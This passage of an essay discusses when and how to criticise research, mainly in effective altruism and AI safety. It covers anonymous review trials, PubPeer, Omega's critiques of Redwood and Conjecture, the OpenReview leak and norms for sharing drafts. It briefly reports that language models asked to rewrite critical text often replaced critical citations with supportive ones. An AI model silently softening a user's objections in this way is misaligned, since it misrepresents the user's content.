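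Habryka argued that authors could not simply ignore Achmiz, because readers who saw a popular question go unanswered would think worse of the author. The moderators had already tried warnings and encouraged authors to block him from their own posts. In 2023, they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. According to Habryka, Achmiz called for social punishment of authors who blocked him, and began doing so again some months after the limit.

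Davis, a friend of Achmiz, disputed the evidence that Achmiz had driven people away. Habryka had written that many top authors cited Achmiz as a top reason for not posting, and had earlier named several. Davis asked one of them, Scott Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could recall no personal experience with him, though he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz became a good one when he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. But Davis also confirmed that the writer Duncan Sabien had kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz, and he quoted other authors who found Achmiz unpleasant.

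Habryka answered that he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis replied that if Achmiz was a threat to the site, such complaints would be expected, so it matters whether they were real.

Davis also thought the ban was unnecessary, since eight users had already blocked Achmiz from their posts. One author who disliked Achmiz's questions had called blocking a good solution, and another who was uncomfortable with him had opposed site-wide bans on the same grounds. Davis thought Achmiz's comments about the authors who blocked him were reasonable, and he valued Achmiz's persistence. Achmiz had once kept telling him that a passage was confusing until Davis cut an analogy he was fond of. Davis thought most people would have spared his feelings and left the essay worse.

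Davis makes the stronger argument about the evidence. The public record shows that one author withheld one essay and several others disliked Achmiz's comments, which is much less than an exodus. But authors who leave a forum seldom say why, and a moderator hears complaints that nobody else does. LessWrong could learn more by checking whether the authors Achmiz had questioned most increased their posting after the ban more than other authors did.

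Even if Habryka was right, his reasons apply to a pattern of comments repeated over years, not to a single reasoned critique of a paper. The ban could still make someone publishing such a critique nervous, because Habryka holds commenters partly responsible for what many readers think they are implying, and wants moderators to be able to police tone without always explaining which words were at fault. Davis complained that this leaves no safe way to express a low opinion. Habryka called Achmiz's politeness passive aggression, and when Davis used the words "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned.

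### Three hard cases

Whether any of these reasons justifies silence depends largely on how powerful the people being criticised are, how many others rely on their work and how sure the critic is. Suppose a correct public criticism would prevent harm B and a mistaken one would cause harm C. A critic who is right with probability p does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

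Suppose a first-year student posts a paper with a faulty statistical test, and 20 people read it. A careful public critique takes 15 hours to write and saves each reader half an hour, or ten hours in total. It might also convince the student to give up research. A short private note could get the paper corrected with much less effort, so the critic should probably send one instead, even if they are certain about the flaw. If the student leaves the paper as it is and 200 people start to build on it, the critic should publish the critique, but can discuss the test without discussing the student's ability. If a senior co-author approved the analysis, it is fair to expect that person to defend it.

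Suppose a well-funded group reports that an AI model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a company cites the figure when it releases the model. A critic notices that every test request was in English. The group's leaders have secure positions and enough staff to write a reply, so the first two reasons for restraint are weak. A junior employee may have run the test, which is a reason to name the group rather than the employee. Opponents of AI safety research might enjoy the criticism, but the model's users need to know about the flaw.

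If misplaced trust in the test would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the critic needs to be only a little more than 10% sure that the flaw matters to justify speaking up. A critic who is that unsure should say so and ask whether the group tested other languages, rather than declare the evaluation worthless. The critic could show the group a draft first, but should not wait long to publish if the company has already released the model. The published version should leave out any requests that get past the safeguard.

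Accusing someone of misconduct requires much more certainty. Suppose a critic finds that two supposedly separate experiments have identical results to three decimal places. The authors may have invented the data, or someone may have pasted the same column into a table twice. If a false accusation of fraud would do nine times as much harm as a true one would prevent, the critic should be more than 90% sure before accusing anyone.

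Critics are easily mistaken about questionable research practices. About 2% of the referee reports that Gerwing and colleagues studied alleged such practices, and every allegation came from a misunderstanding or a disagreement about methods. All of the papers under review were eventually published, so the sample would miss any case in which a referee exposed real misconduct and the paper never appeared. Still, none of the 30 allegations was confirmed, which is a good reason for caution.

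The critic can publish the fact that the numbers are identical, which anyone can check, and ask for the data without alleging fraud or guessing at a motive. An employer or journal can then investigate, as Harvard did in Francesca Gino's case. If doctors are already using the results to treat patients, the critic should publish the discrepancy without waiting for the investigation to end.

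## Does anonymity make criticism more honest?

People who keep quiet because they expect a bad reaction might speak if they were anonymous, even if retaliation is in fact rare, as some effective altruists argue. But anonymity also protects critics who are careless or have a grudge. The best experiments on this trade-off come from peer review, because a journal can randomly choose which reviewers to name.

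### Signed and anonymous reviews

In early 1998, the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. It asked one, chosen at random, to let the authors know their name, and kept the other anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewer was which rated the reviews. The named reviews averaged 3.09 out of 5 and the anonymous ones 3.06, as van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (1999).

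Of the reviewers asked to reveal their names, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who weren't asked, though the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Anonymous reviewers recommended rejection about eight percentage points more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The authors also rated the reviews, before learning whether the journal would accept their papers. They gave reviews that recommended publication an average of 3.20 and reviews that recommended rejection an average of 2.65, while the editors rated the two kinds almost equally. People are evidently poor judges of criticism of their own work. The trial led the *BMJ* to begin naming its reviewers to authors in 1999, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*.

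The *British Journal of Psychiatry* then ran a similar trial and found larger effects. It asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 76% agreed. It randomly assigned 408 reviews by these volunteers to be signed or unsigned. Signed reviews scored 3.35 for quality, compared with 3.14 for unsigned ones. They were also more courteous and took about two hours to write, instead of an hour and 40 minutes. But reviewers who signed recommended rejecting 18% of papers, compared with 33% for those who did not.

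Everyone in that trial had agreed to sign, so it cannot show how signing would affect people who refused. The 57 reviews that refusers wrote over the same period scored only 2.78 on average, so a journal might lose little if they stopped reviewing. But the scale measured qualities such as thoroughness and constructiveness, not whether the reviewer was right, so a blunt but correct objection to a powerful scientist's paper could have scored badly.

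*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of these and other trials. Naming reviewers improved reviews slightly, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. It also cut the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 44%, though the size of this effect varied a great deal between trials. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40 papers out of 100, a 44% cut in the odds would mean named reviewers recommended rejecting about 27.

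Named reviewers were more lenient, which suggests that people soften their verdicts when authors know who they are. The anonymous verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, because the trials had no independent way to tell which papers deserved rejection, and some anonymous reviewers may have been unfairly harsh. In an earlier experiment, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those who had to reveal their names were no better at finding its errors. Signing may therefore affect what reviewers recommend more than how carefully they read.

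### Publishing reviews without names

In a later *BMJ* trial, all the reviewers signed the reviews that authors received, but the journal told some reviewers that it might also post their signed reviews on its website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), this warning had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, but may have made people less willing to review and slower to finish.

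Reviewers seem less bothered by having their reviews published if they can stay anonymous. Five Elsevier journals ran a trial until 2017, most of them starting in late 2014, in which they published the reviews of every accepted paper and let each reviewer decide whether to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) compared 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial. The share of people who agreed to review fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it was already falling and also fell at similar journals that did not publish reviews. After allowing for such trends, Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to review, recommendations or the time reviewers took.

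Only 8.1% of the reviewers let the journals print their names, and those who did wrote noticeably more positive reviews. They decided after writing, so reviewers who had written positive reviews were probably happier to sign them. A reader who saw only signed reviews would get too favourable an impression of the papers. The journals were not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that journals can publish objections to a paper without deterring reviewers, provided they don't require names.

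### Hiding reviewers from each other

Reviewers may also be reluctant to contradict a more eminent reviewer. Many computer science conferences ask a paper's reviewers to discuss it online before the organisers decide whether to accept it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly split 701 submissions to the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and their reviewers, into two groups. Reviewers could see each other's names in only one group. Submitting authors never learned the reviewers' names in either group.

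Rastogi and colleagues looked at 484 papers that had both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior reviewers (students and postdoctoral researchers), and checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision. When names were visible, a senior reviewer's score was closest for 50% of papers and a junior reviewer's for 25%. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The remaining papers were ties.

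The extra influence of senior reviewers, which Rastogi and colleagues regard as undue, could be partly deserved. Experienced reviewers may be right more often, and knowing a colleague's background can help a reviewer understand that colleague's comments. The experiment did not test which decisions were better. The statistical evidence is also modest, because a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 25, and this was one of several comparisons.

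Anonymous reviewers posted about 10% more often in the discussions. The increase came from senior reviewers, while junior reviewers posted equally often in both groups. Perhaps senior researchers also worry about looking foolish or offending a colleague. Anonymity did not make the discussions ruder, but the organiser in charge of each paper could still see who everyone was, which may have kept people polite.

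In a survey that about 23% of reviewers answered, respondents in the anonymous group felt no more comfortable giving their opinions than those in the non-anonymous group. Across both groups, respondents slightly preferred anonymity, and 7% said they had seen dishonest behaviour made possible by visible names, such as authors learning who the reviewers were and pressing them for a good review. However, some respondents had seen famous researchers announce who they were in anonymous discussions to get their way.

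### PubPeer

In all these experiments, an editor or organiser knew who the reviewers were and could ignore an incompetent one. Readers of anonymous public criticism usually have nobody to screen out incompetent critics for them.

The best-known place for such criticism in science is PubPeer, a website launched in 2012 where people can comment on published papers. Commenters can sign their names or use a pseudonym that the site assigns, and authors can reply on the same page. PubPeer asks commenters to rely on evidence that readers can check and not to accuse anyone of misconduct. In a typical comment, someone points out that two images in a paper look identical although they are supposedly from different experiments, and asks the authors to explain.

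A reader can compare two images without knowing who noticed the resemblance, so anonymity barely weakens this kind of criticism. It is harder to say how often PubPeer's commenters are right. A retraction may confirm a comment, but if a journal does nothing, the comment could be wrong or the editors may never have investigated. Journals also have no reason to retract a paper merely because its argument is weak, so their decisions are little help in judging whether more general criticism is accurate.

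Anonymous commenters can still face legal action. In 2014, the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued several of them after the University of Mississippi withdrew a job offer. He blamed their comments on PubPeer about his papers, and he wanted the site to help identify them. A Michigan appeals court ruled in December 2016 that PubPeer did not have to. Keeping the commenters anonymous took two years and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. Someone who posts on an ordinary forum can't count on its owner to put up a similar legal fight, and courts in other places may be less protective.

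### Omega's critiques of AI safety groups

In 2023, an anonymous account called Omega tried to do for AI safety organisations what PubPeer does for papers. Its two main writers, a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, wanted to evaluate groups that had received more than $10 million a year and little outside scrutiny. Like Larks, they had noticed that most criticism of these groups happened in private conversations that newcomers never heard. They believed that signing their critiques would harm their careers.

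The first critique, in March, was about Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received about $21 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy. Omega thought Redwood's results were disappointing for the money. According to Omega, Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers, had twice changed direction in ways that led to people losing their jobs, and left much of its research unpublished. Omega also reported staff burnout and noted that one of Open Philanthropy's leaders sat on Redwood's board.

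Omega argued that one of Redwood's main projects had been almost bound to fail. The project tried to train a language model never to describe someone being injured, and hundreds of researchers had already failed at similar problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that when any ambitious project fails, the failure looks obvious in hindsight. Colleagues had told him that several of his own most successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but taken too long to see that its approach wasn't working. Omega agreed that the choice of problem had been reasonable and promised to make this clearer. After Steinhardt defended the ability of one of Redwood's leaders, some of Omega's contributors revised their opinion of that leader.

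The second critique, in June, was harsher. It concerned Conjecture, a London start-up that had raised about $10 million, mainly from commercial investors. Omega considered most of Conjecture's published research poor, advised people to work at almost any other AI safety organisation, and urged funders not to give the company more money until it had dealt with these concerns. Omega also alleged that Conjecture and its chief executive had misrepresented themselves to funders and government officials, but gave few details because its sources had asked for confidentiality.

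Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. It agreed that its research output had been weak, as it had already said publicly, but complained that it could not answer allegations about unspecified private conversations. It also said that most of the critique drew on confidential discussions with people who had been deciding on grants. Omega denied this and estimated that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and its own impressions. Anonymity did not prevent a useful exchange about the research, because both sides could point to published work, but readers had no way to resolve the dispute about the chief executive's honesty.

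Both organisations and several other researchers saw drafts before publication. Omega kept a public log of its later changes. It deleted a complaint about unwanted flirting after learning that the incident had not happened at Redwood's office, and made the tone of the Conjecture critique more neutral. It also explained which alternative jobs it had in mind and who might still be happy at Conjecture.

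One commenter thought Omega's advice against working at Conjecture required very strong evidence, especially from people who had never worked there. Another replied that nobody asks for proof when someone publicly recommends an employer, so a warning should not need more evidence than a recommendation. The first commenter was mostly persuaded, but still thought Omega should have worded the advice more cautiously. The exchange improved the argument, and it did not depend on who Omega was.

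Criticising anonymously was still painful. The non-technical author wrote that the Conjecture critique had taken many weekends and that the days after its publication had been hard. Some comments implied that the critics wanted to deceive people. The author suspected that readers would have been kinder to named critics, and wrote that "sometimes it feels like people don't realize that we are people too". One reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques offered to help with the next one, because they thought the field needed more of them.

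### The demand for disclosure

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to Omega, accepted that anonymity can help whistleblowers but called it an obvious route to abuse. Omega had warned readers not to assume its writers were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The reply demanded that they immediately disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and asked the community to agree on principles for anonymous criticism.

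The demand for disclosure has some merit, because a reader would interpret the critique of Conjecture differently if one of its writers had failed to get a job there or worked for a group competing for the same grants. But the disclosures could easily have revealed who the writers were. Suppose 80 people worldwide had at least four years of experience in technical AI safety. If Omega's researcher disclosed working at a university, perhaps 20 candidates would remain. Also naming a funder might reduce that to five, and adding a rejected application to Conjecture might reduce it to one.

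The reply was also anonymous. A commenter pointed out that if people were afraid to sign even a complaint about anonymous critics, Omega's fears looked more reasonable. The writer saw no inconsistency, because the reply relied on known facts instead of private accusations, and offered to be verified if the community created a process for it.

### Interviews without names

80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that gives career advice, had already tried a milder form of anonymity. It interviewed people whose work it respected and offered to publish their answers without attribution. It released the answers between October 2019 and June 2020, in 15 instalments covering 23 questions. Topics included the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community and of 80,000 Hours itself, and the myths people felt they had to support in public.

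The interviewees disagreed with each other and sometimes with 80,000 Hours. One thought people should expect to stay in a job for several years, while another suggested looking for a better one almost immediately and leaving after about six months. Several named groupthink as one of the movement's biggest problems. 80,000 Hours showed some tolerance of criticism by publishing unwelcome opinions, and because it had chosen the interviewees, readers knew they were not random strangers.

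That choice also excluded people whose work 80,000 Hours did not respect. One reader still found it hard to know how much weight to give the advice without knowing each person's field, employer or role. For example, someone who has always had secure funding may sincerely advise others to take risks. Most of the published questions also invited general opinions, which are much safer to publish than a judgement of a particular group's research.

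### Details that identify the critic

The more useful a criticism is, the more likely it is to identify its author. Someone who had worked as a funder wrote on the EA Forum that even anonymous surveys don't reveal what grantees really think. A grantee can hardly make a precise complaint without revealing which grant it concerns, and therefore who they are. Grantees are left making general remarks such as "the process was too slow", which are of little use to the funder.

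Writing style can also help identify an anonymous critic. A respondent to the survey by Rastogi et al. worried that authors who also review papers could recognise their own anonymous reviewers by comparing the wording of the reviews they received with that of colleagues whose names they had seen in another discussion. Language models make such comparisons much less tedious. A suspicious manager can give a model an anonymous post and signed writing by each member of staff, and ask whose writing is the closest match.

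Identifying an author by writing style is less reliable than it may look. Suppose a tool recognises the true author 90% of the time and wrongly matches 2% of other people, and that 200 people could have written a critique. On average, it will match about five of them, each with an 18% chance of being the author. But if the critique mentions a meeting that only ten people attended, a match among those ten has an 83% chance of being the author. Style and content together therefore reveal much more than either does alone. Even a wrong match could harm the person it identifies.

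A critic can also disguise their writing style by having a language model rewrite the text neutrally. Someone criticising an AI company should not use that company's chatbot for this. The rewrite removes favourite phrases and punctuation habits, but it cannot hide what the critic knows, which could still identify them. It may also weaken the criticism. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models often replaced a critical citation with a supportive one, so a critic should check that the rewrite keeps their objections.

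### The OpenReview leak

Anonymity can also fail through no fault of the critic. OpenReview is a website that many AI conferences use to manage peer review. On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, learned that a bug in the site let people find out the names of authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour. An hour after that, the organisers discovered that someone was circulating details of 10,000 ICLR submissions. They had all the public copies they knew of taken down by 1 December, but people who had seen the names could still remember them or keep private copies.

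When the OpenReview data leak happened, ICLR reviewers were still discussing papers with the authors, and ICLR soon received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion. The organisers did not publish a count, so it is unclear how common retaliation was, but some reviewers clearly had good reason to want anonymity. At ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on natural language processing, reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the leak, so it could have influenced only a few late ones, according to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). But those reviewers may still meet a resentful author when they apply for a job.

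Conferences responded by threatening penalties. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) warned that anyone who used or shared the names could have their papers rejected without review and be banned from its conferences for several years. These penalties should deter public harassment, but they are less useful against an author who quietly remembers a reviewer's name and votes against that person's grant two years later.

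### Letting one trusted person know

Between signing everything and trusting a stranger, there are several ways to give readers some information about a critic without giving them a name.

| Arrangement | Who knows the critic's name | What readers have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Published journal review without a name | The editor | The review, and the editor's choice of reviewer |
| Curated interview | The interviewer | The answers, and the interviewer's choice of people |
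| Lasting pseudonym | Possibly nobody | The argument, and earlier work under the same pseudonym |
| New anonymous account | Possibly nobody | The argument alone |
| Critic vetted by a panel | The panel | The argument, and the panel's statement about the critic |

A lasting pseudonym is the simplest improvement on a new account. Larks reviewed AI safety groups for years under one, so readers could compare each new judgement with earlier ones. Careless criticism would have damaged the pseudonym's reputation, and that risk restores some of the accountability that anonymity removes. But each post gives people more clues to the writer's identity, and a researcher with only one criticism to make can't build a reputation this way.

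*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* proposed a panel of a few trusted people from different organisations, who would check an anonymous critic's credentials, funding and possible biases. They could then state, for example, that one of Omega's writers was an experienced researcher who had never applied to Conjecture or worked for a competitor. Readers would get the most important part of the disclosure demanded in the reply, with much less risk to the writer. A single verifier, such as a journalist or a lawyer, could do the same with fewer opportunities for the name to leak.

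Verification can fail. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities, even though the organisers were supposed to know who their reviewers were. A panel that speaks to each critic in person could avoid this problem, but in a field as small as AI safety, its members would probably know the critic, the organisation and their shared funder. Critics who fear powerful people in the field might trust an outsider more, although an outsider would find it harder to judge their expertise.

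A panel would also have to decide how much to check. Even if it had confirmed that Omega's writers were competent and had no stake in the outcome, it would not have known whether Conjecture had misled government officials. To judge that, it would also have needed to speak to Omega's confidential sources and hear Conjecture's response to what they said.

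## Can private feedback replace public criticism?

Critics who write only to the researchers whose work they are criticising don't need to hide their identity from the public. Those researchers may also find it easier to admit a mistake in private. If private feedback corrected research as well as public criticism does, it would matter much less that so many researchers are reluctant to criticise each other openly.

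Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, relied on both private feedback and public criticism. It published its reasoning in unusual detail for years, then concluded that most of the useful criticism it received came through private relationships.

### Why Open Philanthropy published less

In 2007, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, attacked large foundations for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. He called this "mind-blowing arrogance" and said even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside opinions. At the time, he believed useful knowledge was so widely scattered that nobody could predict who would have it, so a foundation should publish its views in detail and invite anyone to respond. He also thought foundations risked little except embarrassment by doing this, since they don't answer to the public.

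Experience made him more sympathetic to the foundations. *Challenges of Transparency* (2014), published on GiveWell's blog and later on Open Philanthropy's, explained that a funder can rarely describe its own results without describing someone else's. If a grant disappoints, an honest account embarrasses the grantee, and good groups may then avoid the funder. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy therefore let organisations comment on drafts, sometimes for weeks or months, and hesitated to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. An organisation that GiveWell was considering as a top charity could withdraw after seeing a draft, and readers would learn only that it had declined to take part.

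Karnofsky still thought openness was worth the trouble. Writing for the public exposed errors in his organisation's thinking, and readers trusted its recommendations more because they could check any claim that surprised them.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, gave several reasons. Decisions relied increasingly on specialists' judgement and long conversations, which were hard to set out in public. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they gave only a broad outline of the case. Detailed write-ups could also help a grantee's political opponents anticipate its plans, or damage the funder's reputation if people misread them. Separate staff now wrote the public versions, so writing them no longer also produced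 the funder's internal record of its reasons.

Karnofsky was most surprised by how little he had learned from strangers. After nearly a decade of publishing, he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his organisation's mind. Valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with Open Philanthropy beyond public debate. Careless publishing could damage those relationships and leave the organisation without its best critics.

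Karnofsky's account is good evidence about what one funder learned, because he had once expected the opposite. But he also said that outsiders had never seen the full case for many grants, and critics who don't know why a funder made a grant can't easily say where it went wrong. GiveWell, by contrast, publishes its calculations in spreadsheets. According to one EA Forum user, it has revised its estimates many times after public feedback, and has dropped whole programmes when its original reasons turned out to be too optimistic. Even in private, grantees who fear a funder may leave out the objections it most needs to hear.

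Open Philanthropy said another reason for writing less was to be able to leave out details that made a grantee uncomfortable, without the omission looking very unusual. A missing explanation makes readers suspicious when a funder explains 95 grants out of 100, but reveals almost nothing when it explains only 30. Explaining fewer grants protects grantees from embarrassment, but it also deprives other donors of a warning.

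### What outsiders lose

Karnofsky had mainly counted the benefits to Open Philanthropy, and several readers replied that other people benefited more. One said its published research had saved them months of work. Another always started with its reviews and conversation notes when looking into a new cause, and pointed out that sharing information through private networks excludes capable people who don't know anyone. A third argued that as a funder becomes more expert, it learns less from publishing while everyone else learns more. If so, the funder's own interests are a poor guide to how much it should publish.

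Karnofsky partly conceded this. He remembered his own frustration as an outsider and wondered where the next well-informed critics would come from if every serious conversation happened in private. This is a problem for the kind of criticism he valued most, because a funder can rely on a few trusted critics for several years, but some will lose interest or join its staff, and their successors will need public material to learn from.

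The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term problems, once published much franker explanations of its grants. Its *April 2019* report covered 21 grantees and $875,150 in grants. Oliver Habryka wrote 14 of the explanations and answered questions about them on the EA Forum. One reader found the report more informative than a typical GiveWell report, but noticed that Habryka now had to defend every write-up against commenters who were sometimes petty or rude. The reader expected this to discourage such reports in future.

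A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, Habryka noted that his explanations had become less detailed. The pandemic had disrupted his plans, and he had decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about what it could achieve. EA Funds, which runs the fund, later launched a database that lists each grant's recipient, amount and project summary. EA Funds still considered the old reports excellent but said they had taken a lot of time. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) did publish another set of grant recommendations for April 2023. An employee of EA Funds said that the fund was by then making about 200 grants a year, too many for the detailed reasoning that had been possible when it made only 27 in a round.

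These explanations point to workload more than to offended grantees, although arguing with commenters was part of the workload.

Open Philanthropy's write-ups had also become short. Grilo (2024) looked at the largest grant in each of its 30 areas of work in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*. The grants averaged about $14 million, and 23 of the 30 explanations were one paragraph long. One commenter thought it was a travesty that so many valuable analyses stayed private, but blamed readers who expect every analysis to be free of errors. Another suggested publishing parts of the original grant applications, which would take almost no extra work.

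Coefficient Giving now publishes even less of its reasoning. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund has a database of the vast majority of its grants, except in rare cases where publication would endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. It stopped writing brief summaries of grants in mid-2025. Donors can find out who received the money but often not why, so someone who thinks a grant to an AI safety group was a mistake can't tell whether the funder already knew about the weakness and accepted it.

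### Ten people who find the same flaw

Private feedback and public criticism help different people:

| | Private note | Public critique |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Can correct a mistake without embarrassment, or ignore it | Face pressure to answer, but other people can defend them |
| Readers | Learn of the problem only if the authors publish a correction | Can compare the criticism with the answer |
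| Funders | May hear nothing, or hear a complaint that the authors cannot answer | See the same arguments as everyone else |
| Other critics | Don't know that anyone shares their doubts | Can add evidence, or discover that they were wrong |

A private note is enough if the authors can fix the problem, such as a wrong number in a draft, before anyone relies on the work. It works much less well once people have read the paper.

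Suppose ten researchers separately read a published safety test for AI systems, and each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it has a particular flaw. Each then finds evidence that raises the probability to 60%. That seems too low to justify public criticism, so each sends the authors a private note without knowing about the other nine. If the ten pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability to 98%. Only the authors have seen all ten notes, and they have the strongest reason to explain each one away.

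If the first researcher had published their criticism, the other nine might have saved a total of 54 hours or spent the time checking something else. Their opinions would have been less independent, because people who have read one objection tend to look for the same one. But a public discussion would have shown whether the ten researchers had separate evidence or had all noticed the same clue.

Readers can lose out even when a private exchange goes well, because they don't see it. The blogger dynomight, in *Arguing without warning*, imagines a critic who writes to an author, finds the reply convincing and drops the matter. Some readers would have rejected that reply, but they never think of the objection and go on believing the author. Others share the critic's doubt and would have accepted the reply, but they don't bother to ask and go on doubting a sound argument.

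### Showing the authors a draft

Many critics compromise by showing their targets a draft before publishing. Karnofsky does this whenever he writes about someone, unless they are an outright adversary, and sees essentially no case against it. He tells them when he expects to publish and makes clear that they can't veto the piece. He corrects inaccuracies and will accept a reasonable delay, but he doesn't wait indefinitely for a reply or write anything he doesn't believe. He almost always learns something that improves the text. Because the practice also protects his relationships, it has made him willing to criticise more.

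Karnofsky's experience may not apply to people with less power. Most people would answer a major funder promptly and politely. A doctoral student who sends a draft to a senior professor can't count on that, and may worry about whom the professor is contacting.

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who blogs as jefftk, argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) that critics should usually show an organisation their post before publishing it. An organisation that gets no warning must either drop its other work to respond immediately, perhaps over a weekend, or reply later, when many readers have moved on. Kaufman recommended about a week's notice and said that critics had no duty to change anything in response. He made exceptions for urgent matters, for organisations that might retaliate and for critics who wanted no further contact after a bad experience. As a good example, he cited a critique of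 a charity evaluator's estimate of how much therapy benefits the rest of the recipient's household. The critic had shared it early, so the evaluator could publish a detailed reply at the same time.

The academics who write the blog Data Colada, and who investigated Francesca Gino's work, send authors a draft seven days before publication and link to any response (*Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors*, 2019).

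The practice need not take long. Elizabeth, an EA Forum writer who had been wary of it, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organisations. Ten of the 14 approaches got a reply by the start of the next day, which Elizabeth thought was probably faster than usual.

Some criticism may never be published if writers are expected to share drafts with the organisation first. Kaufman wrote his post in one sitting, and knew from experience that he doesn't always finish a post if he has to wait to publish it. He accepted that sharing drafts would lose a few good posts. In the comments on *Run Posts By Orgs*, a member of the team that runs LessWrong argued that it would lose some of the most important ones, because people who feel frightened or tricked by an organisation may stay silent rather than tell it their plans. If sharing drafts becomes the norm, those who publish without doing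 so may be too frightened to explain why, and readers may suspect them of bad faith.

Expecting critics to contact an organisation first can still deter some criticism, even if people who would otherwise not write at all are exempt. Claiming the exemption makes a critic look lazy, so few will do it. *Productive criticism*, a guide to sharing drafts, suggests waiting a week or two for a response and warns that longer delays can amount to silent vetoes.

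Another commenter asked Kaufman whether people who praise an organisation should show their drafts to its biggest critics. Kaufman thought this would be good but hard to arrange. Currently, praise can appear immediately, while criticism is delayed by a week and some of it never appears. Readers who don't allow for this will think too well of the organisation.

### The report on Nonlinear

Effective altruists argued about advance notice most fiercely after Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on 7 September 2023. Pace worked at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Nonlinear was a small effective altruist organisation whose founders lived and travelled with some of their staff. Pace used pseudonyms for two former employees who feared retaliation and alleged that Nonlinear had treated them badly. Nonlinear disputed much of the report.

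Pace spent well over a hundred hours on his report on Nonlinear and told readers he had looked for negative information, not a balanced picture. Less than a week before publication, he sent the founders a summary of the allegations. He then spoke to them for three hours, about 60 hours before the report was due. They asked for a week to gather evidence that some of the claims were false, and he refused. They received the full draft less than a day before publication. One founder later counted 14 allegations in roughly the first fifth of the draft that Pace had not raised in the conversation. Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel if he published the report "as is". It later said it had only wanted the extra week, but several readers thought the threat was also meant to make him change the text.

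Habryka, Pace's colleague, defended the refusal. He feared that Nonlinear would use the week to put pressure on the former employees, who could get help more easily once the dispute was public. He expected the delay to waste about 40 hours of work, because it is hard to concentrate on anything else during such a conflict. He also thought some people could talk critics out of their concerns without answering them, as he had heard Sam Bankman-Fried used to do. He argued that requests for more checking, each of which might sound reasonable, together stop most people from publishing.

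In *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains (2023) argued that the refusal had let avoidable errors through. The writer had not heard of either organisation until that December, when Nonlinear published a long reply. Pace had reported that only one person had gone through Nonlinear's programme for new projects, but Nonlinear listed five others. He had also reported that nobody in the house was willing to fetch vegan food for a sick employee, but Nonlinear said someone there had. Two hours before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, sent Pace messages that contradicted one of the claims. Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

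Some of these corrections depend on Nonlinear's own account, and they don't refute everything the employees alleged. Pace had expected any further evidence to concern details, and he still believed that working at Nonlinear had hurt both employees. But waiting a week would have let him remove some of the errors. One commenter pointed out that 20 more hours of checking was a small addition to the 150 or so already spent on the investigation, and that refusing to wait doesn't prevent retaliation. Habryka later said it was quite plausible that they should have waited.

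Kaufman said he had never meant his advice for a case that involved alleged mistreatment and a threat to sue. Giving the authors a week is much less risky in ordinary criticism of research. Someone who finds a flaw in a published benchmark, for example, can usually prove it from public data and has no frightened witnesses to protect.

Even in harder cases, critics can limit the delay. A reader suggested that Pace could have offered to consider any evidence that arrived within a week, and then published. He could have started that week while still writing, as long as he gave Nonlinear the specific claims. The EA Forum's moderators offer to approach the organisation for critics who are afraid to do so themselves. This spares the critic an unpleasant conversation, but the organisation still learns of the criticism in advance and may be able to work out who supplied the information.

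## Can criticism be rewarded or commissioned?

Advance notice and private notes can make criticism less unpleasant, but the work still goes unrewarded. Prizes, publications and fees give critics a reason to do it. An invitation to criticise may also protect a critic's reputation, because readers are less likely to suspect hostility in someone who was asked to find faults.

### The 2022 contest

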